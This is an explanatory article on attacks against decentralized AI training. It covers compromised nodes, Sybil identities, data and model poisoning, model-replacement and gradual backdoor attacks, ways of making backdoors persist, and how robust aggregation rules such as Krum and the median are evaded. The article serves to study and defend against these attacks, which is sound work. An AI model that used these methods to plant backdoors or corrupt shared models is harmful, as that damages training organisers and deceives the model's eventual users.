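# Security risks of decentralized AI training: compromised nodes, local data poisoning and Sybil identities

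## What is decentralized training, and where can an attacker enter it?

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers that belong to many different parties and exchange data over the internet. Companies normally train large language models in data centres, where thousands of specialised chips are connected by very fast cables and have a single owner. In a decentralized run, the chips may be on different continents, and their owners may be companies, universities or hobbyists who do not know one another. Supporters hope to pool enough of this hardware to build large models without a large company's budget. The security risk is that the organisers let machines they do not control change the model, and some of the owners may want to damage it, hide something in it, or collect payment for work they never did.

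### One training round

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. Training means giving the model text, measuring how badly it predicts the next word (the loss), and shifting every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient is the list of shifts computed from one batch of text.

Most decentralized runs use data parallelism: every node, meaning one participant's machine or cluster, holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is a convenient example, because Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the arithmetic of a round. At the start every node holds the same parameters; call them θ. Node i takes 30 training steps on its own share of the text, which fills about 20 minutes, and ends with slightly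 different parameters, θᵢ. It then works out the difference:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

This difference is the node's update, the change to the model that it proposes. Engineers call it a pseudo-gradient when, as here, it sums up several local steps. The node compresses its update and uploads it to online storage that the other nodes can read. Every node then downloads the n updates chosen for the round, averages them, and changes its own copy of the model accordingly:

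new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here α is a step size, which the team kept at 1 for most of the run. Aggregation means combining updates into one change to the shared model, and its simplest form is plain averaging. The exchange takes about 70 seconds. All copies are then identical again, and the next round starts.

The second formula does not depend on where an update came from. It can still add the update to the sum if the node's owner computed it from the assigned text, from other text, or from no text at all.

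The nodes' contributions also have to be added together, and training runs differ in which nodes do this. In Covenant-72B, every node computes the total itself from files that all nodes can read. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, used a ring instead. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the nodes pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour until every node has the total. A node in a ring handles other nodes' contributions as well as its own, so a hostile node can tamper with both.

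### Why nodes exchange so rarely

Inside a data centre, the copies of the model synchronise after every step. Home internet connections are too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a model of 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

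Low-communication training gets around this by having each node take many local steps between exchanges. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, published in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that nodes could take up to 500 steps on their own with only a small loss in quality. INTELLECT-1 used a more cautious 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes on a node with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The exchange that followed took between two and ten minutes, depending on how far apart the nodes were. Covenant AI's engineers used only 30 steps per round but compressed the data they exchanged much more heavily. Each node selects 64 numbers from every block of 4,096, rounds them to two bits each before sending them, and carries the remainder over to later rounds.

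Decentralized training lowers model quality, and the effect grows with the number of nodes. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Its rough extrapolation to 10,000 nodes is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of six.

The effect on security is harder to quantify. When nodes synchronise after every step, each message corresponds to one batch of text, and anyone who has the model and the batch can recompute it with fairly little computation. Under low-communication training, the other participants receive only a starting point and an end point, and the steps in between stay on the node. For Covenant-72B, a single message covers 30 steps of 192 text sequences, each 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), or almost 12 million tokens. To check that message by repeating the work, an inspector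 would need an equally powerful machine for another 20 minutes. So there are fewer exchanges to inspect, and each one covers more unobserved work.

### Splitting the model, or sharing out the answers

Data parallelism requires every participant to own a machine large enough for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism does not, because each node holds only some consecutive layers, runs them, and passes the results to whichever node holds the next ones. The intermediate numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations. During training, gradients travel back along the same path. Pluralis Research, a start-up, trained its 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B this way, in seven stages. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage and average their parameters from time to time, so a hostile node can still attack through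 the averaging. It can also tamper with the activations and gradients it returns for every piece of text that passes through it. Pluralis kept the first stage, the last stage and the averaging on its own machines and let outsiders join only the middle stages.

The other design distributes reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developers' software reinforces the attempts that score well. Most nodes download a recent copy of the model, generate answers to maths or coding problems, and send back the text. Only a smaller group of machines uses the scored answers to update the model's parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind, on a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 nodes took part, by Epoch AI's count, and generating answers used four times as much compute as training. Slow connections do less harm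 in this design because the answers can come from a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the same reason why this phase suits scattered hardware better than pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. An attacker in such a network has to influence the model through the answers that nodes send back.

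### Whose machines, and who may join

The word "decentralized" covers two situations with very different risks. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling training "distributed" when one entity coordinates it across several distant sites, and "decentralized" when it runs on computers contributed by a community. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in the first way, largely because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), however, calls both kinds decentralized and classes Meta's Llama 3 as the "organizational" kind.

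Private company runs and community runs use almost entirely the same decentralized training techniques. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that Google researchers developed for Google's data centres. A 12-billion-parameter test of that method spanned four regions of the United States, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). To put a malicious node into a company's private run, an attacker must break into the company or recruit someone inside it, whereas joining a community run may only require signing up.

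Kryś and colleagues' strict definition also requires that no central entity coordinate the work, and they concede that no training protocol had fully achieved this by mid-2025. A year later, Avraham and colleagues wrote of Pluralis-8B that "this run was not decentralized", because it depended on the company's own nodes. Taken literally, the term would apply to hardly any existing system. More commonly, it means that independent parties own the nodes, even if an organiser runs some central services. This looser sense is the useful one for security, because who owns a machine determines who can tamper with it.

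Community runs also differ in whom they admit. In a whitelisted run, the organisers approve each contributor beforehand. Contributors then have names and reputations, which deters open sabotage, although an outsider may still break into an approved machine. Anyone may join a permissionless network without approval. Covenant-72B was permissionless, but a validator, a participant that checks and scores others' contributions, chose whose updates entered each round. Pluralis-8B falls between the two. Its developers call it permissionless, and anyone could apply, but an admission server first inspected each applicant's hardware, connection and software. They explain that an unknown peer "may be underpowered, unreliable, or adversarial".

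### The debt to federated learning

Most research on attacking and defending such systems comes from federated learning, an older, related method in which phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model on data that never leaves them. Each participant trains locally and sends only its update to a central server, which averages the updates and returns the result. In some versions there is no server, and the participants average the updates among themselves. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, describes both forms. Many results carry over because the training round is broadly the same as the one described above.

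Two defences from that field appear often in the literature on decentralized training. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with rules that limit the effect of a minority of bad updates. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide individual updates and reveal only their sum, which protects private data but also makes a bad update harder to find.

Federated learning research only partly matches the decentralized training of large language models. Federated learning may involve thousands of small devices, whereas a round of Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates from machines with at least eight top-end chips each. Many of the security experiments used image classifiers with millions of parameters, far smaller than today's language models. Participants in federated learning also usually keep their training data private, whereas the organisers of Covenant-72B prepared the text and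 assigned it to the nodes. A checker who knows what data a node should have trained on can test the node's update against it, which a checker in a hospital network could not do.

### How large the runs have become

Early projects relied on volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which a community used consumer hardware to finish a job in 22 days that would have taken a standard eight-chip server over three months. Start-ups then took over, and the models grew quickly.

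| Run | Parameters | Training text | Who could join | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Whitelisted | 30 providers; up to 14 nodes at once |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Whitelisted | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 1.1 trillion tokens | Permissionless | at least 70 over the run; 16.9 per round on average |
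| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Open to applicants, with an admission check | 330 contributor nodes |

The figures for Consilience, a project of the start-up Nous Research, come from the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues compared with their own model. The checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

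In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day. It also found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI does not expect decentralized training to catch up this decade. Catching up would take about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Judging by the largest volunteer-computing project and the Bitcoin network, it thinks decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

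Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest finished decentralized run in December 2026. It took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which falls inside the range Epoch AI had given for earlier projects. Frontier compute has kept growing at about five times a year, on the trend Epoch AI updated in November 2026, so the gap between decentralized and frontier training has probably widened this year. A larger decentralized run may follow. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan, public in April, for a trillion-parameter run on the section of the Bittensor blockchain network where Covenant-72B had trained. But Covenant AI left Bittensor on 10 April in a dispute over governance, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, and the plan may not produce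 a trained model.

### Three ways in

An attacker can enter a training run through the updates that nodes send, their local data or the identities of the participants. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update directly, choosing numbers that serve his purpose regardless of the data the node holds. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a model trains on. The node may then follow the training procedure faithfully, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong. Identity matters because averaging gives each participant a share of the influence. A party can claim several shares by using Sybil identities, which are participants that appear separate but are all under its control.

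Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to make the model worse. Others want to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Some attackers don't care about the model and only want to collect credit or payment without doing the assigned work, which is called free riding.

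| Entry point | To degrade the model | To plant a backdoor | To free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update (model poisoning) | Send numbers that raise the loss | Send numbers that add the hidden behaviour and leave the rest intact | Send a copied or invented update |
| Local data (data poisoning) | Train on junk or mislabelled text | Train on examples that pair the trigger with the wanted response | Train on less text than assigned, or on easier text |
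| Identity (Sybil identities) | Put more bad updates into the average | Spread the backdoor over several updates | Collect several rewards for one machine's work |

The fake participants in the identity row do no harm to the model until they send something, so in practice an attacker combines them with one of the other two entry points. In the other designs, the top row covers more than false updates. A pipeline node can falsify activations, and a node in shared reinforcement learning can falsify answers.

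Faults can do much the same damage as attacks. An overheating chip or a software bug can also send nonsense into the average, so researchers call any node that may send arbitrary data, whether through malice or a fault, a Byzantine node. Pluralis-8B's software shut a node down when it found invalid values in the node's gradients. This rule is a sensible guard against broken hardware, but it runs on the contributor's machine, so a hostile owner who got altered software past the admission check could remove the rule.

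## How can one compromised node corrupt the shared model?

A node can turn hostile because its owner wants to harm the training run or because an attacker has taken over an honest owner's machine. The other participants see no difference, since a hijacked machine sends its updates under the honest owner's name.

### Hostile owners and hijacked machines

An attacker needs only suitable hardware to join a permissionless network. If a run accepts only whitelisted machines, hijacking one is probably easier for attackers than getting their own approved. John Cvetko, a security specialist writing for the professional body ISC2, warns that poor security at one partner can let attackers inject faulty updates that affect the whole shared model.

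Training machines make good targets because they constantly load files that other people made. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution, meaning that the victim's computer runs a program of the attacker's choice. The paper is about coding agents, but a node that joins a decentralized run partway through also has to obtain training text and a copy of the current model. In the simplest version of the attack, which Microsoft describes, an attacker hides malware in a model file, and the malware runs when someone loads it. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they are little use against a backdoor, which is stored in the model's parameters and contains no program to find.

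Attackers can also take over a node through ordinary software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole cloud login details as soon as the user started Python, the language in which most AI software is written. Microsoft (2026) analysed an intrusion through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models and often holds the keys to both. *Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins) describes how IBM's security testers used tampered models to run their own code on two commercial training platforms. None of these cases involved a node in a decentralized run, but they show that an honest owner can lose control of a machine through routine work.

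*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an attacker who has compromised a node controls its data and training procedure, can alter the result before sending it, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the rule for combining updates or the training on honest nodes.

### A plain average gives one node full control

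With no limit on what a node may send, this freedom is enough to dictate the outcome of a round. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it in two lines. Suppose n nodes send updates V₁ to Vₙ, and the system combines them with any fixed weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them zero:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

Plain averaging is the case where every weight is 1/n. Let U be the result that the attacker wants. If he controls node n, he sends

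Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the first formula cancels all the honest updates, leaving F = U. The proof works for any weights as long as the hostile node's weight is not zero, so giving trusted nodes more weight does not help. The organisers could set the hostile node's weight to zero, but they would first have to know which node it was.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows what every other node has sent, but in a plain average he can do nearly as well by guessing the sum of the honest updates. If his guess is off by some amount, the result misses his target by that amount divided by n.

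One compromised node can reverse the average of all the nodes' updates by sending a large enough value. Covenant-72B averaged about 16 contributing nodes per round. If 15 honest nodes send +1 for a single parameter, the sixteenth must send −31 to turn the average into −1, because (15 − 31)/16 = −1. The hostile update is then 31 times as large as any other, so an obvious defence is norm clipping, which shrinks every update that exceeds a set size.

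### What remains possible under a size limit

If each node can send only values between −1 and 1, the attacker can pull the average down most by sending −1. The average is then (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875, so the parameter still moves in the right direction, but an eighth more slowly than if all 16 nodes were honest.

The result is different when honest nodes disagree on a parameter. Suppose seven honest nodes send +1, seven send −1 and one sends 0. Their contributions cancel, so the attacker's +1 moves the average by 1/16. By repeating this for 16 rounds, the attacker can move the parameter as far as 16 honest nodes in full agreement would move it in one round.

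Honest updates rarely cancel exactly, but their random disagreement does not protect the model for long. If each of the 15 honest nodes sends +1 or −1 at random, their combined effect on the parameter typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The attacker's effect overtakes the honest nodes' typical effect after 15 rounds. After 100 rounds, the attacker has moved the parameter by 6.25, compared with about 2.4 typically for the honest nodes.

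A real update contains millions or billions of numbers, and the limit usually applies to the size of the whole list (the square root of the sum of the squares). Honest nodes spread their changes over all the parameters that help to predict text, so an attacker who changes only the few that matter to him can change those more and still stay within the limit.

Backdoors are easier to plant than general damage. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to counteract the updates that honest nodes have in common. This also raises the loss, which organisers monitor, and they can respond by returning to an earlier checkpoint. A backdoor affects the model's behaviour on inputs that rarely appear in honest nodes' data, so their updates do little to counteract it, and the loss on ordinary text stays the same.

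A very small change can corrupt a model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the model's basic computing units. It also found that frontier AI agents could spot the edits. These edits were made directly to the model, which is easier than getting a change through the averaging of nodes' updates.

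Experiments confirm that an attacker can also corrupt the model gradually when updates are averaged. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, trained a small word predictor by federated learning, with the tightest limit on update size that did not slow honest training. The attacker submitted one of the ten updates in each round he joined. A standard backdoor attack needed 40 such rounds before every trigger they tried worked every time.

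Enforcing a size limit also requires seeing each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. In a ring like INTELLECT-1's, a running total may be large because it contains many honest contributions.

### Model replacement

The model-replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues is the best-known demonstration of what one node can do when the size of updates isn't limited. The attacker trains his own version of the shared model, which does its normal job well but also contains a backdoor. He then enlarges his update by as much as averaging will shrink it, a factor of 100 in these experiments, so that his version replaces the shared one. The attack applies Blanchard and colleagues' proof, but the attacker can treat the sum of the honest updates as zero because they nearly cancel late in training.

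The researchers tried this on two standard tasks:

| | Image classifier | Word predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 Reddit users |
| Chosen at random each round | 10 | 100 |
| Backdoor | Label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds | Finish a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose |

One attacker, chosen for one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the normal task. In another test, a single update planted ten backdoors in the word predictor. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and normal accuracy fell by less than 1%.

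The researchers also tested attacks over 100 rounds in which the attacker controlled a fixed share of the participants. For the word predictor, 8 attackers among about 80,000 participants were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Attackers who only poisoned their own data and otherwise trained as instructed needed far larger numbers. The paper's introduction gives 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

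Limiting the size of each update made the attack much harder. With this limit and some added random noise, the backdoor still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 5% of the 1,000 participants in a round. Limits strict enough to stop it also made the model clearly worse at its normal task.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The larger of the two models had about 7,000 times fewer parameters than Covenant-72B, and the intended setting was phones using secure aggregation, where nobody can inspect a single update. Inspection might not have helped anyway, because a backdoored model that was also trained to look normal got past even fairly sophisticated detectors. Such detectors have to tolerate large differences between honest updates because the participants' private data vary so much. In Covenant-72B, the organisers assigned the text and other participants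 could read every update, so an update a hundred times too large should be easier to reject. The slow push is probably the more realistic threat to a run like that.

### Recent attacks on language models

Two 2026 papers test that kind of attack during fine-tuning of models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. The nodes train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the original model, which stays unchanged.

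In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) connected 16 nodes without a central server. In each round, every honest node averaged its own adapter with those of three neighbours. The single hostile node trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word, ignored what its neighbours sent, and took part in all 24 rounds.

The attack success rate on the honest nodes barely changed for about ten rounds, then climbed steeply. By the end, the attacker's neighbours refused on average between 48% and 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and the dataset. In one of the four combinations, the researchers tracked the worst-affected honest node, which reached 78%. Without an attacker, the figure was 5%. Honest nodes that had absorbed part of the backdoor also passed it on to their neighbours, although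 none of them had trained on a poisoned example.

The loss on clean text did not reveal the attack. In all four combinations, it ended within about 0.01 of the loss in a comparison run that excluded the hostile node from every average. The success rates are less certain because they varied widely between repetitions. For one combination, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points over three runs.

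*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a single attacker much weaker. A server averaged the adapters of ten participants for 20 rounds. With one hostile participant, five kinds of backdoor attack had an average success rate of 10%, and three of the five failed completely. The average rose to 16% with two hostile participants and 38% with three. With four, it was 68% in a test where the trigger makes Meta's Llama 2 model respond with abuse.

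The paper's own quality check makes these figures hard to interpret. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Under plain averaging, Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of more than 250,000, which is worse than picking tokens at random. A model in that state has lost its normal abilities, and its users would notice something was wrong even without a trigger.

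The attacker's share of each average probably explains much of the gap between the two papers. In the first experiment, the hostile node supplied a quarter of each of its neighbours' averages, but a lone attacker in the second supplied only a tenth. In a typical round of Covenant-72B, one update made up about 6% of the average. By that measure, a single node has less influence in a large pre-training run than in either experiment, but it has many more rounds in which to act. The amount of training text and the batch size in Covenant-72B imply roughly 5,500 rounds, compared with 20 or 24 in the experiments.

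Adapters create another vulnerability because a participant sends each one as two tables of numbers, and only the product of the tables changes the model. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that two tables can each look harmless but multiply into a harmful update, which standard anomaly detectors missed.

### How long a backdoor lasts

In the 16-node experiment, the attacker stayed throughout. If an attacker leaves or the organisers remove them, the honest training that follows may erase the backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as how well an attack keeps its effect through further training, defences or a change of task.

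Backdoors planted through averaging tend to fade. A backdoor depends on particular parameters having particular values, and honest nodes use many of the same parameters for ordinary tasks, so each round of their updates may overwrite the attacker's values.

How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on when it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. When planted very early, while honest participants' updates were still large and pointed in similar directions, it soon disappeared. After about the first 1,000 rounds, it tended to last because the honest updates had begun to cancel each other out. Backdoors triggered by common phrases also disappeared sooner, probably because honest participants' data contained those phrases too.

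Zhang and colleagues tried to make backdoors last longer. Most of an honest update's size is concentrated in a small fraction of the parameters, so they had the attacker change only the others, which honest nodes seldom touch. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it still worked more than half the time after the attacker left. In their main example, a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, a standard backdoor lasted 11 rounds and the modified one lasted 67. When the trigger was a single common word, the standard backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the modified one lasted 122.

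The method also worked in a test with 100 devices per round, where the attacker sent only 150 of 300,000 updates. The modified backdoor lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the standard one. Across ten language and image tasks, the modified backdoor usually lasted two to five times as long as the standard one.

These times are short for a pre-training run. At about 21 minutes per round, 67 rounds of Covenant-72B would have taken roughly a day, or just over 1% of the run. The comparison is loose, since how many rounds a backdoor survives depends on the model and on how much honest training each round contains. Still, it suggests that an attacker removed halfway through a long run has probably lost most of his work. The end of a run is the most important time for organisers to check contributions, because a backdoor added in the final rounds has to survive very little further training.

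Developers normally fine-tune a model after pre-training and before releasing it, but evidence from language models suggests that this may not remove a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme, describes backdoors that withstood standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on deliberately difficult inputs. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that kept working at high rates after fine-tuning on other datasets. This evidence does not come from attacks in which the attacker's updates were averaged with those of honest nodes. A backdoor that reached the model as a small part of each round's update may be weaker to begin with.

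## How much do robust averaging rules protect against?

A size limit applies to each update separately. In robust aggregation, the machine that combines the updates (the aggregator) compares them with one another and reduces the influence of outliers. This only works if most nodes are honest and honest nodes send similar updates.

### Four rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The aggregator sorts the values the nodes sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of nodes is even.

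For the trimmed mean, the aggregator also sorts the values for each parameter, but it drops a fixed number at each end and averages the rest. It has to drop at least as many values at each end as there are hostile nodes, so the organisers must guess in advance how many nodes will be hostile.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Suppose there are n nodes, of which up to f are hostile. The aggregator then

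1. measures the squared distance between every two updates, by adding up the squared differences over all parameters;
2. gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours;
3. uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen in this way.

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. The aggregator starts from a guess v, normally the combined update from the previous round, and limits how far each node can pull the result away from it:

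new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is node i's update, ‖xᵢ − v‖ is its distance from the guess v, and τ is the maximum distance allowed. An update within τ of the guess counts in full. If an update is further away, the aggregator keeps its direction from the guess but shortens the distance to τ. Ordinary norm clipping does the same but measures from zero.

### A worked example

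Suppose five honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter. Their average is 1.04, which an ideal rule would give. A sixth, hostile node sends either −31 or 0.9. In the table, the trimmed mean drops one value at each end, Krum allows for one hostile node, and centred clipping starts from 1.0 with a limit of 0.2.

| Rule | Attacker sends −31 | Attacker sends 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −4.3 | 1.017 |
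| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 (a tie) |
| Centred clipping | 1.0 | 1.017 |

The value −31 pulls the plain mean down to (5.2 − 31)/6 = −4.3 but barely changes the results of the other four rules. The median is 1.0 because the two middle values are both 1.0, trimming removes the −31 along with the honest 1.2, and centred clipping treats the −31 as if it were 0.8.

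When the attacker sends 0.9, an honest node has sent the same number, so the attacker can't be identified from the list. The plain mean is then closer to 1.04 than the median or the trimmed mean is. Under Krum, both copies of 0.9 tie with both copies of 1.0, so the attacker's value may become the whole network's result. The error is small in every case, but the attacker can push the result in the same direction again in the next round.

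The example also shows why Krum ignores distant updates. A simpler rule would pick the value with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding nodes can defeat this rule. If one sends −31 and the other sends −4.3, the average of all seven values is −4.3. The average has the smallest total squared distance, so the simpler rule picks the second attacker's value. Krum ignores the −31 when it scores the honest values because it is too far from them.

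### What the proofs guarantee

| Rule | Hostile nodes the proof allows | Out of 16 nodes | Main condition on honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 6 | Noise is small compared with the true gradient |
| Median | Fewer than half | 7 | Values are not too lopsided |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than half, and no more than the number dropped at each end | 7 | Extreme values are very rare |
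| Centred clipping | Up to 10% | 1 | Typical distance between updates is limited |

Krum's proof guarantees that the update it chooses points, on average, towards lower loss. For the median and the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves limits on how far the finished model can be from the best one. For centred clipping, the squared error is at most the product of a constant, the share of hostile nodes and the honest nodes' typical squared distance from one another. The constant in the proof is 4,000, which makes the guarantee very loose, but Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make it tight.

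No rule that only compares updates can protect against half the nodes being hostile. Suppose eight of 16 nodes send 1 and the other eight send −1. The rule receives the same values whichever group is honest, so it must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in at least one. The attackers can move their value as far from the honest one as they like, so the error has no limit. Anyone who can pose as a majority of the nodes therefore defeats every rule of this kind.

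Protection weakens well before that point. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly modified Krum and limits its squared error to κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean, where

κ = 6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f))

With 16 nodes, κ is 6.4 for one hostile node and 27 for seven, and for eight its formula divides by zero. Engineers often prefer Multi-Krum because it works better in practice, but it had no such guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

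Large models rarely meet the conditions of these proofs. For 16 nodes with one hostile, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be about 5.9 times as long as the typical error in an honest node's estimate. This condition is harder to meet late in training, when honest updates largely cancel out. The proof for the median requires several times more machines than the model has parameters. No large run has close to that many, so the median may still work in one, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

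The error also grows with the number of parameters, because small errors in each of them add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean at √d times the lowest achievable error under weaker assumptions about honest updates, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000.

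Some rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%. It uses one node's work per round and discards the rest, which defeats the purpose of pooling computers.

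### Attacks that stay inside the normal spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned the 0.9 case into a general attack. The hostile nodes use their own data to estimate the average and spread of honest updates, then all send the same update, shifted slightly from the average in every parameter. Some honest updates lie further from the average than this, so a rule that discards outliers tends to discard those and keep the hostile ones.

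Krum is especially vulnerable because honest updates to a large model scatter around their average in many different directions. Two honest updates are therefore usually further from each other than either is from the average, so an attacker's update that stays near the average looks more typical than an honest one.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Bulyan, one of the defences they tried, runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then applies a form of trimmed mean to them.

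| Rule | Share of accuracy lost to sabotage (20% of nodes hostile) | Attack success rate of a backdoor (24% hostile) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% |

Plain averaging did best on both counts because the honest nodes' updates diluted the attackers' small shift. It still isn't safe, because one huge update ruins the average. In another test, on handwritten digits, a stronger version of the backdoor worked every time against plain averaging.

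The backdoor lowered accuracy on normal images from 59.6% in an undisturbed run to between 52% and 56% under the three defences. Organisers training a new model have no undisturbed run for comparison, so they might not notice the drop.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks designed for particular averaging rules. In each round, the attacker estimates which way every parameter would normally move and looks for updates that push it the other way but that the rule will still accept. In the experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 nodes, and the organisers were assumed to know this number and to have set up their defence accordingly. The table gives the error rates of a small neural network on handwritten digits.

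| Rule | No attack | Mislabelled training data | Tailored attack, knowing only the attacker's own nodes | Tailored attack, knowing all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |

Mislabelled data did Krum no harm, so a test with only crude attacks would have made it look safe. The results are consistent with the proofs because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the proofs describe how the error shrinks as data and machines are added but ignore constant factors. In practice, a constant factor can determine whether a model is usable.

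The researchers also tried a different kind of defence, in which the aggregator tests each update on a separate set of examples and drops the updates that raise the loss most. This worked well against the attack designed for the trimmed mean but often failed against the one designed for Krum.

### Using each node's history

The rules described so far treat each round separately, ignoring what each node sent in earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with any such rule, attackers can cause an error that further training cannot remove. Honest noise largely cancels out over many rounds, but a steady hostile shift accumulates, as with the slow push under a size limit.

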